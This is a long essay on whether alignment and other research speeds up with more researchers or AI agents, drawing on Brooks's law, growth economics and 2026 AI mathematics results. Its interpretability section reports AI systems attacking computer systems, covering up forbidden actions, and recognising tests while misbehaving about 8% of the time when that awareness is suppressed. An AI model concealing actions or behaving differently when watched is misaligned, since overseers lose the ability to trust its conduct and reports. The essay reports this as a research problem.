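If support doubles everyone's speed, as Soares thinks possible, the paths take 10 to 30 years instead of 20 to 60. A single supported researcher can then expect to finish in 20 years, as soon as an unlimited number of unsupported researchers could. Four supported researchers can expect to finish in 14.

Some of his readers collected ideas for doing this. Assistants could cook for the researcher, mow the lawn and track down sources. Experts in particular areas of mathematics could be on call to answer questions that would otherwise take days of reading. A good manager could prevent burnout and keep several people focused on one task. Someone also proposed a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that perhaps 1% would succeed. At those odds, a hundred teams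 would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

The cooking and gardening only save hours, like Grace's coffee lids. Expert tutors look more useful, because when one subject has to be learned before the next, a tutor shortens each step in the sequence. Nobody in the discussion gave a measurement of how much any of these would help, and Soares's factor of two is also a guess.

### Theory and observation

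As a rule of thumb, Soares expects alignment research to be easier to divide the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave. Suppose researchers want to know whether 50 AI models lie when a user pressures them. Fifty people can test one model each. But somebody first has to decide what counts as a lie for a system that may not have beliefs in the ordinary sense, and 50 people won't decide that 50 times as fast as one person.

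Empirical alignment research, which tests alignment methods by experimenting on existing models, is mostly at the divisible end of this range. Conceptual alignment research, which develops theory and basic concepts that experiments or formal proofs can't directly check, is at the serial end. Soares places a lot of current research in between.

One reader complained that all of Soares's examples of serial progress came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial activities. Engineering is much easier to divide, as its acceleration in wartime shows. A defender of Soares replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. The defender argued that once someone has invented a framework, a huge number of engineers could implement and improve it in parallel.

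In this reply, most of the labour may be divisible, but the serial part comes first. The reply also assumes that understanding has to come before building. Another reader offered nuclear reactors as a counterexample, since mostly safe designs took thousands of people, many years, and data from earlier reactors and meltdowns. The same reader doubted that even an alignment genius could have predicted the faults of today's language models, such as making things up, without seeing the models first. Learning from accidents is also serial, because each new design has to come after the last one fails. Like the whole-system tests on Yudkowsky's 2017 list, it can't start until there is a system to test. It is also a poor plan for any system whose first serious failure could leave no chance to try again.

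A different objection is that the field's habits make the work more serial than it needs to be. Academic journals reject work that reinvents what others have already done, so researchers have to read one another and build on what they find. The online community where much early alignment theory appeared rewards fresh ideas instead, and one participant thought the community could have understood agency years sooner by building on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Peer review also divides up the work of finding mistakes, because several referees can check a paper while its author moves on. If this is right, better institutions could remove some of the seriality Soares sees. However, rules that make people build on existing work help only if the existing concepts are sound. If they aren't, the rules would tend to prolong the kind of error that Soares thinks takes a generation to correct.

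It is also hard to know which work is serial before doing it. One reader pointed out that favouring serial problems makes sense only if somebody can identify them, which may take the results of divisible research. A survey of how 50 models behave might show that a supposedly deep theoretical problem never comes up, or that everyone has overlooked a different one.

Some researchers accept that Soares may be right but continue their experiments. One argued that if alignment needs decades of conceptual work, humanity is probably doomed, so it makes sense to bet that it doesn't. This is a reasonable way to choose a career when the deadline is fixed, but it is less convincing for someone who could help postpone the deadline, because more time would improve the odds if alignment does need decades of work.

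### How the field divided its work in 2025 and 2026

When Soares wrote about stacking, one reader estimated that only about 300 people were doing anything that sounded like AI safety. Some single papers now have almost a tenth that many authors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has 29, from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and sets out the unsolved problems of one branch of alignment so that others can take them up.

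Funders are trying to divide the whole subject in a similar way. In July 2025 the UK government announced the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million led by its AI Security Institute (AISI), with partners including the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the government's page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*. At that size, £15 million would pay for 15 to 300 projects. The fund was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The same article mentioned a larger British programme, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency's (ARIA) £59 million Safeguarded AI project.

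UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* sorts questions by academic discipline, such as information theory, and favours areas that the institute thinks AI safety researchers underrate. This is a sensible response to the stacking problem, because a specialist in information theory can answer a well-posed question in the field without sharing Christiano's intuitions or anyone else's.

But somebody has to pose the questions well first, and the agenda's questions are better developed in some areas than in others. Many concern scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check), especially debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. UK AISI says it wants to bring other areas up to a similar level of detail. Researchers had been developing debate for years before the fund existed, so it makes sense that work on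 it is the easiest to divide. That fits the view that alignment work becomes divisible once somebody has supplied a framework, but it doesn't show how long the remaining frameworks will take.

Several teams can work on theory too. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes research teams in category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification and the integration of AI into society. PIRAMID, a group doing fundamental research, published a plan in 2026 that sets targets for each of its teams for the next 6 to 12 months and aims to combine their separate lines of research. If plans like these work, they will be stronger evidence against Soares than more grants would be, because theorists will have had to build on one another's results. It is too early to tell whether they will work. PIRAMID says it has been a small team until now and expects to revise some of its bets.

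### Interpretability as a test case

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing by looking inside it. It is a good test of Soares's reasons because it includes both work that is easy to divide and work that is hard to divide. A thousand people or AI agents can examine a thousand parts of a network at once, but first somebody has to decide what the meaningful parts are.

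The obvious candidates are neurons, the simple units that become active in response to certain inputs. Early researchers studied them in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 and found some that seemed to make no sense, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. On this view, studying neurons directly is hopeless until someone untangles the concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the first in untangled form, and studied that instead.

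In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this had been a mistake. He thinks that he and Chris Olah misread the example they found in 2019, which introduced superposition to the field. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, without changing its size or training data. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, he estimated that about 90% of the neuron responses had one main function and only 2–4% remained mysterious. An OpenAI project he started in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

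If Cammarata is right, interpretability spent years building on the sort of subtly bad concept that Soares warned about. Hiring more people to train sparse autoencoders wouldn't have exposed the mistake. But Cammarata, who had helped make it, corrected it himself about seven years later, so the field didn't have to wait for a new generation. Thinking harder might not have gotten him there much sooner. A paper he worked on in 2021 included a version of his current explanation in a subsection, but he hadn't yet watched neurons develop during training, which has since become easier. Better tools also helped him, as did changes to network design that other people had made to improve learning, not interpretability. The conceptual step therefore depended partly on work that could be divided among people.

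Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis, but others have found some support for it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons in openly available models to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (by the pseudonymous testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's findings but points out that nobody knows whether they apply to companies' models with unpublished designs.

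Some of the lost time came from more ordinary mistakes in how researchers measured progress. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) admit that they made significant tactical errors in that work. They judged autoencoders largely by how accurately they reproduced a network's activity, without knowing how much accuracy would make them useful. They learned far more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. If they had run such tests from the start, they could have moved on sooner with the same staff.

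Good tests matter even more when many people share the work. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random settings. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis appeared to find social emotion in a dead salmon. They want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives. Adding researchers will mostly produce more explanations, both real and spurious, until the field can tell them apart.

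The teams at DeepMind and Anthropic have since turned away from the most ambitious version of the work. DeepMind's team gave up on reverse-engineering networks completely and now picks problems on which it can measure progress. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning may catch less.

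This more practical research divides well, and it has produced results that didn't require a complete theory of how the model works. Twenty people wrote Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). They trained one copy of a language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a further copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Nanda and colleagues cite an earlier success with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When Lindsey's team partly suppressed the model's awareness of being in a test, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

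A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might not have found them if they had considered only plans with a payoff within ten years. The DeepMind researchers don't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment. But a team that needs results within 18 months can't begin a step that takes five years. If Soares is right about what alignment requires, these teams are speeding up work that wasn't causing the delay. Lindsey's reasons for the change are mostly problems that Anthropic already has with its current models, and the company can't put off dealing with them until the theory is ready.

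## What happens in other fields when more people join?

Soares based his case on a few famous discoveries and his own small field. Software engineers and economists have a longer record, and some have measured how output changes as teams grow.

### Brooks's law

Brooks described a project in which three programmers have four months to do 12 person-months of work, with a milestone due each month. They reach the first milestone a month late. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager needs four and a half people and hires two more. One of the original three has to train them. If the training takes a month, only two people make progress during it, which leaves the team of five one month to do seven person-months of work. They also have extra work, because dividing the job five ways instead of three wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. The project ends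 up as late as if nobody had joined.

From this he drew Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted this was an outrageous oversimplification and added that a project's minimum length depends on its sequential steps. He thought lack of calendar time had ruined more software projects than all other causes combined.

Brooks based his law on experience and arithmetic, and later writers have disputed it. The software engineer Steve McConnell (1999) argued that if the original schedule was hopeless, nobody can know when the team would have finished without the new hires, so nobody can tell whether they delayed the project. Hsia, Hsu and Kung, quoted in Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, concluded that adding people to a late project always raises its cost but delays it only if enough of its tasks must be done in sequence.

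Bertrand Meyer (Communications of the ACM, 2019) thought Brooks's law mostly described bad management. He preferred a rule that McConnell had drawn from several published studies and cost models, which says that a competent manager can spend money to shorten a project's most efficient schedule, but never by more than 25%. This is more optimistic than Brooks's law, but it sets a firmer minimum. Under this rule, a project whose most efficient schedule is 12 months can't be finished in less than nine, however many programmers work on it.

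Studies of real teams mostly find that extra people help, but by less and less. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev et al., 2022) analysed 201 open-source projects on GitHub, with teams of two to about 1,700 people. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling team size went with a 22–30% fall in output per member, so total output still rose to between 1.4 and 1.6 times its previous level. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis et al., 2025) repeated the analysis with four data-extraction tools and found the same negative relationship between team size and output per member each time.

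*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) defends a rival finding, that open-source output grows faster than the team. Gote and colleagues suspect that such results come from samples with too many small teams. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes one study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which the benefit of size began to fade above ten. Neither side measured how long a fixed job takes. Large open-source projects also attract people who contribute once and leave, which lowers average output per contributor even if nobody slows anyone else down.

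### The duplication parameter

Economists who model growth represent the same problem with a single number. In a widely used model that Charles Jones published in 1995,

speed of progress = δ × N^λ × A^φ

Here N is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of knowledge and δ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) captures whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ (lambda) captures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, researchers stack perfectly, in Soares's sense. If it is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

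| λ | Speed after doubling the researchers | Researchers needed for double speed | Researchers needed for ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times as many | 22 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 32 times as many | 100,000 times as many |

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of λ and found a low average of about 0.2, though the estimates vary a lot. They tend to be higher when economists measure research effort by labour, or use statistical methods designed to separate cause from correlation, and lower when the sample contains only rich countries. Sequeira and Neves also found some sign of publication bias. The figures from Gote and colleagues correspond to a λ of about 0.5 to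 0.6, though for code rather than discoveries. Companies may also hire more researchers because progress has slowed, which makes the extra researchers look less useful than they are.

λ may also change as a project grows, which is a bigger problem for anyone planning a large expansion. The earlier example was a project with four years of serial work and 36 person-years of divisible work. When nine people work on it, adding a few more speeds it up about as much as a λ of 0.5 would predict. The equivalent figure is 0.2 with 36 people and about 0.02 with 360. An economist who measured 0.5 at nine people and assumed it would hold for 900 would expect the project to take under ten months, when it would take just over four years.

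### Trammell's ceiling

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organization Epoch AI, thinks forecasts of automated AI research depend on this kind of extrapolation. The forecasts concern a feedback loop in which AI researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more and better AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such a loop could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Models of this loop usually allow for a λ below 1, but they assume that each doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

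In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. Doubling a factory's inputs can at least yield twice as much of the same product, but if two research teams write the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing. He imagines a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

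He calls tools like the simulator "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide work, carry it out side by side and put the results back together. His model treats it as a second input:

effective research effort = the smaller of (research inputs) and (what parallelization technology can absorb)

If a field's tools can coordinate only 10,000 researchers, a million will achieve no more than 10,000 until the tools improve. Trammell thinks such tools have usually kept up, and that fields have more often been short of researchers. Automation could very quickly make tools the bottleneck instead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the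 thousands that leading developers now employ.

Under the standard model, economists can look at the past to see whether the loop would take off. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it, they expect progress to keep accelerating. Trammell still requires this, but adds a condition about how quickly parallelization technology improves, which gives three cases:

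- If it improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising.

He describes two bottlenecks in AI research itself. One is that experiments have serial depth, because some computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening a single experiment takes something like faster chips. Researchers also can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, storing all the possible versions would take a structure so large that light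 could not cross it in the age of the universe.

The other is coordination, because a million AI researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell expects this to be much easier for AI than for people. New copies can start with the same knowledge as the old ones, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. They also presumably won't leave to found competitors. AIs currently think too much alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than any human team. He expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together usefully, followed by a new limit.

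Trammell argues that economists and forecasters have left parallelization technology out of their models, and that almost nobody has tried to measure it. He doesn't claim that these limits will prevent an explosion, or even delay one. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks don't stop explosive growth in their model if task automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

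### Testing the ceiling with AI agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. One candidate is NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Researchers could see when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools change that point. Fixing the time matters because if a larger group got further, its progress might slow after it used up the easy improvements, and researchers couldn't distinguish this from a failure to divide the work. A cheaper option is to study past improvements to NanoGPT. If most work independently of one another, people could have found them at the same time, but if many work only in combination, they probably had to come in order.

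METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, used NanoGPT to estimate that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In early runs, AI agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. This comparison covers total cost, so it doesn't measure how much faster a thousand agents would be than ten.

Other experiments have varied the number of agents directly, mostly on programming tasks. In a small test on 46 tasks, *CooperBench* (2026) found that success fell from 68.6% with two cooperating agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared several ways to organize agents and found that teams had to process 1.6 to 6.2 times as much text as a single agent to match its performance. The models behind these results are now old, but even in November 2026,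 *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reported early gains followed by diminishing returns, as Brooks would have expected.

Better organization does help. That paper's remedy is named after the surgical team that Brooks recommended, in which one programmer does the crucial work and the others support them. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) tested a simpler method, making agents communicate through shared files. With eight agents, this cut the text they produced by about 42% on work that needed a lot of messages. It only added overhead on sequential work, where the files already carried each result to the next agent. This kind of parallelization technology reduces the effort of communicating, but an agent that needs another agent's result still has to wait for it.

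### Buying time

A company in a hurry can also pay for several approaches to the same problem at once, before it knows which will work. Suppose each approach takes a year and has a one-in-five chance of success, regardless of how the others do. The company tries one batch after another until something works.

| Approaches tried at once | Expected wait in years | Expected number of approaches paid for |
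|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 20.2 |

Trying five at a time shortens the wait by 70% and costs about 50% more, which would be a very good deal for many companies. Going from ten to 20 nearly doubles the cost but saves less than six weeks, and the work takes at least a year in every case.

Studies of industrial research found similarly rising costs. Around 1970, the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues asked managers at American manufacturers how much sooner they could have finished particular innovations, and at what cost. Companies could usually have finished sooner by spending more, but each extra month saved would have cost more than the last. These were managers' estimates of what would have happened, so they are better evidence of how costs rise than of the most time a company could have saved.

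The Covid vaccines are an impressive recent example of faster development. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorized the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The previous record, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s, was about four years. Governments paid for several kinds of vaccine at once. Companies made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and prepared large trials while smaller ones were still running. Regulators read the data as it came in instead of waiting for a complete application.

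Volunteers in the Pfizer trial still had to wait three weeks between doses, and the US regulator wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second. More money could not have shortened those 12 weeks or so. The trial also needed enough volunteers to catch Covid, and its final analysis included 170 cases among roughly 44,000 people. Enrolling twice as many people would have cut the wait for those cases roughly in half, so that wait only looks serial.

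The programme also began with much of the slowest work already done. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to modify RNA so that it provoked less inflammation. In the 2010s, other researchers studying a related coronavirus learned how to hold its spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. The 11 months therefore show how quickly people can test and produce something when they already know roughly what to make, but not that a crash programme could have made the earlier discoveries as quickly.

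### More code, but few more releases

AI has already made one part of software development much faster, so economists can measure the effect on the rest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work by themselves, with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who adopted all of the tools produced 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes), but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

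The economists' explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For example, if the two count equally at some stage, doubling the AI's contribution raises output by 21%, and making it unlimited raises output by only 26%. Brooks's rule of thumb gave planning a third of a project's schedule, coding one-sixth and testing half. If coding took no time, a project on that schedule would finish only 1.2 times as fast.

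*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument, treating the novel part of a job, which still needs human judgement, as the serial fraction in Amdahl's law. But a bottleneck caused by busy people isn't necessarily serial. A company can hire more reviewers, and an AI that writes more reliable code needs less review, as Demirer and colleagues point out. They also found no rise in the total use of new apps across four marketplaces, but can't tell whether the apps are poor or people need time to discover them. Their data leave out most software that companies write for themselves.

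### Alignment compared with software and vaccines

Brooks's law holds partly because newcomers need training and partly because some tasks must be done in order. The first reason may hardly apply to AI researchers, who can start with everything their predecessors knew, but the second still applies. A developer who suddenly gets a million AI researchers is therefore less likely to be slowed down by them than to find that most of them have nothing useful to do.

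Alignment could copy some of the vaccine programme by funding many approaches at once and preparing tests before anyone has a method to try. But the vaccine makers knew which vaccines worked because they could count how many people fell ill in each group, and alignment researchers have no trial like this for a system much more capable than any they have studied. If nobody can tell a method that works from one that only appears to, the company in the example doesn't know when to stop, so the arithmetic of parallel approaches no longer applies. Researchers also can't be sure that they have finished their equivalent of the work on RNA and spike proteins, and MIRI's researchers think most of it is still to be done.

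The estimates of λ carry over least well because they average over whole economies. Nobody has measured λ separately for alignment and capabilities, and MIRI's argument depends on the difference between the two values. Suppose that alignment needs another four years at the current pace and AGI another five, and that automation gives both fields a thousand times as many researchers. If λ is 0.5 for both, alignment takes less than seven weeks and AGI about eight, so alignment still finishes first. If λ is 0.5 for capabilities but 0.2 for alignment, AGI arrives in about eight weeks, while alignment takes a year.

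## Has AI mathematics shown that years of theory can be done in days?

Soares took most of his examples of slow, serial progress from mathematics and physics, so recent AI results in mathematics are the strongest test of his view so far. In 2026, AI agents took days or hours to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Whether alignment research could speed up similarly depends on which part of the mathematical work the agents made faster.

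### The largest projects of 2026

Three companies have described large projects in some detail. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) covers two results about the equations of fluid flow. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) and Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) cover computer-checked proofs of theorems people had already proved. The number of agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem comes from Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026).

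| Result | AI agents | Time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations (OpenAI) | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Chose the problem |
| Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI) | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for the computer-checked version | Chose the problem, moved agents to it and passed ideas between groups |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | Dozens | 11 days | Chose the theorem and left the agents largely to themselves |
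| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom) | Dozens | 24 days | Gave the agents a blueprint and directed them |

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. It had been open for about 90 years and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's agents found a flow that breaks down when a smooth outside force acts on it.

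OpenAI began on 1 September by setting a new internal model to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier ones. It asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. The agents first succeeded with the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and later shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the agents. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

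### How much thinking fits into 88 hours?

Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about 100 years working around the clock, or a person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. The true figure may be lower, because OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result, which took about 50 hours. If all 10,000 worked only for the last 38 hours, the total is about 43 agent-years.

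Neither figure measures how much serial work the agents did, because agent-years, like person-years, count parallel and serial work alike. The amount each agent wrote is a better guide. OpenAI reports about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for Navier–Stokes, which is 13 million for each of 10,000 agents, or roughly 10 million words. Someone thinking at a talking pace of 150 words a minute would need about 1,100 hours to think that many words, a little over half a working year. This is a crude measure, since people also think without words, but it suggests that each of the 10,000 agents, working in parallel, did something like half a working year of serial thinking in four days.

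On 6 October, OpenAI released its next results, 372 of them, from an attempt on about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of them as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper prices very roughly at $100 to $1,000. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the results. For those, N was 1 in the formula T = (S + P/N)/k, so dividing the work among agents can't explain the speed. The agent must have thought much faster than people do, or found a shorter route.

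These successes are a selected sample, though, because OpenAI released nothing on the other 91% of the problems. They show that some old problems had solutions that could be found in a few hours, but they are weaker evidence about the rest. They also show that a problem's age is a poor guide to how much serial work it needs. A problem can stay open for 50 years because few people work on it, or because each attempt has only a small chance of finding the right idea.

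Counting solved problems has a different weakness. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AIs and people with heavy AI help solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which has no precedent in the history of science. But output can rise without any single piece of work getting shorter, because many problems can be worked on at the same time. The 88 hours and the three hours are therefore better evidence for an argument about serial time than the number of problems solved.

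### Formalizing a known proof

Anthropic's and Axiom's agents took proofs that people had already found and rewrote them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a multi-year effort to formalize the theorem since 2024. He explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude's version follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, while his own project follows a more modern proof.

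The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in roughly 15,000 pages. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the blueprint that Axiom's staff gave the agents. The blueprint draws on 139 papers and books.

The 24 days were spent formalizing a known proof, so they don't show that decades of theory can be done in days. A team formalizing a known proof has nearly all the main intermediate statements on the first day, so one agent can assume step 19 and prove step 20 while another is still proving step 19. The mathematicians who discovered the proof couldn't do this, because they didn't yet know what step 19 would be. Formalization is therefore much more parallelizable than discovery. Lean also makes it easy to combine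 the pieces, because the computer checks each proof and nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. This makes Lean a good example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology.

Axiom's project did need some new mathematics. The published arguments contained 34 noteworthy problems, and the most serious forced the team to prove the Unbalanced Group Theorem a different way. The work also produced a new result in group theory. But the team was repairing a plan that people had already completed.

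### Solving a stated problem

The Navier–Stokes agents had a precise question and a lot of earlier work to build on, though no finished proof to follow. Most experts omitted the outside force from the problem because they expected it to make no difference, as Scientific American explains. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realized that this force might make the equations break down. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, by the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), outlines their strategy. They build the flow in stages, adding a smaller and finer ripple each time, so that the flow comes closer to breaking down while the force stays smooth.

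Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up this approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement, with help from AI. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they used it to show that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force.

OpenAI says it started work after hearing rumours that it later traced to Buckmaster and Alpöge. It acknowledges that they solved the forced Euler problem first, but says that its own proofs differ significantly from theirs and that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before they released it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products, however, and the company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from this use helped to improve its models.

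The dispute affects how long the work took. If nothing leaked, OpenAI's agents went from the published literature to a proof in 88 hours, and the company learned from the rumour only that such problems might now be solvable. If something leaked, part of Buckmaster and Alpöge's year should be counted too. In either case, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already drawn attention to the force.

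In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved with heavy AI assistance that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the proof follows "one of the expected paths". A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and the mathematicians then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, that an internal AI model had written entirely in Lean. From a very early look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of links between number theory and other branches of mathematics. If so, the AI finished a long series of steps that each built on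 the last, and mathematicians had spent decades on the earlier ones.

Some of the October proofs look more original. One settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information unlike the standard ones, but she suspects that a more natural proof exists.

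Other mathematicians recognized familiar methods in surprising places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his, replacing a curved space with an object from another branch of mathematics, in the solutions to two problems with no obvious connection. He called both solutions deeply creative. Tim Santens had considered another result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". The methods in these proofs already existed, but people also do a lot of good mathematics by finding unexpected uses for known methods, so it would be unfair to dismiss the proofs as recombination.

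### Inventing the concepts

Subhash Khot formulated the Unique Games Conjecture, and Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed another of the October problems, about quantum computers, in 2007. OpenAI's model found the opposite answer to the quantum problem from the one most experts expected, but in both cases people had worked out what to ask. Aaronson describes the researchers whom AI has overtaken as those who cared about "crisply-stated problems".

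Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede ask in *After Math* (2026) whether mathematics is now close to being "solved", as many people say chess and Go are. The comparison works best for problems somebody has already posed, because mathematicians also constantly decide which new questions are worth asking, while the goal of chess is fixed.

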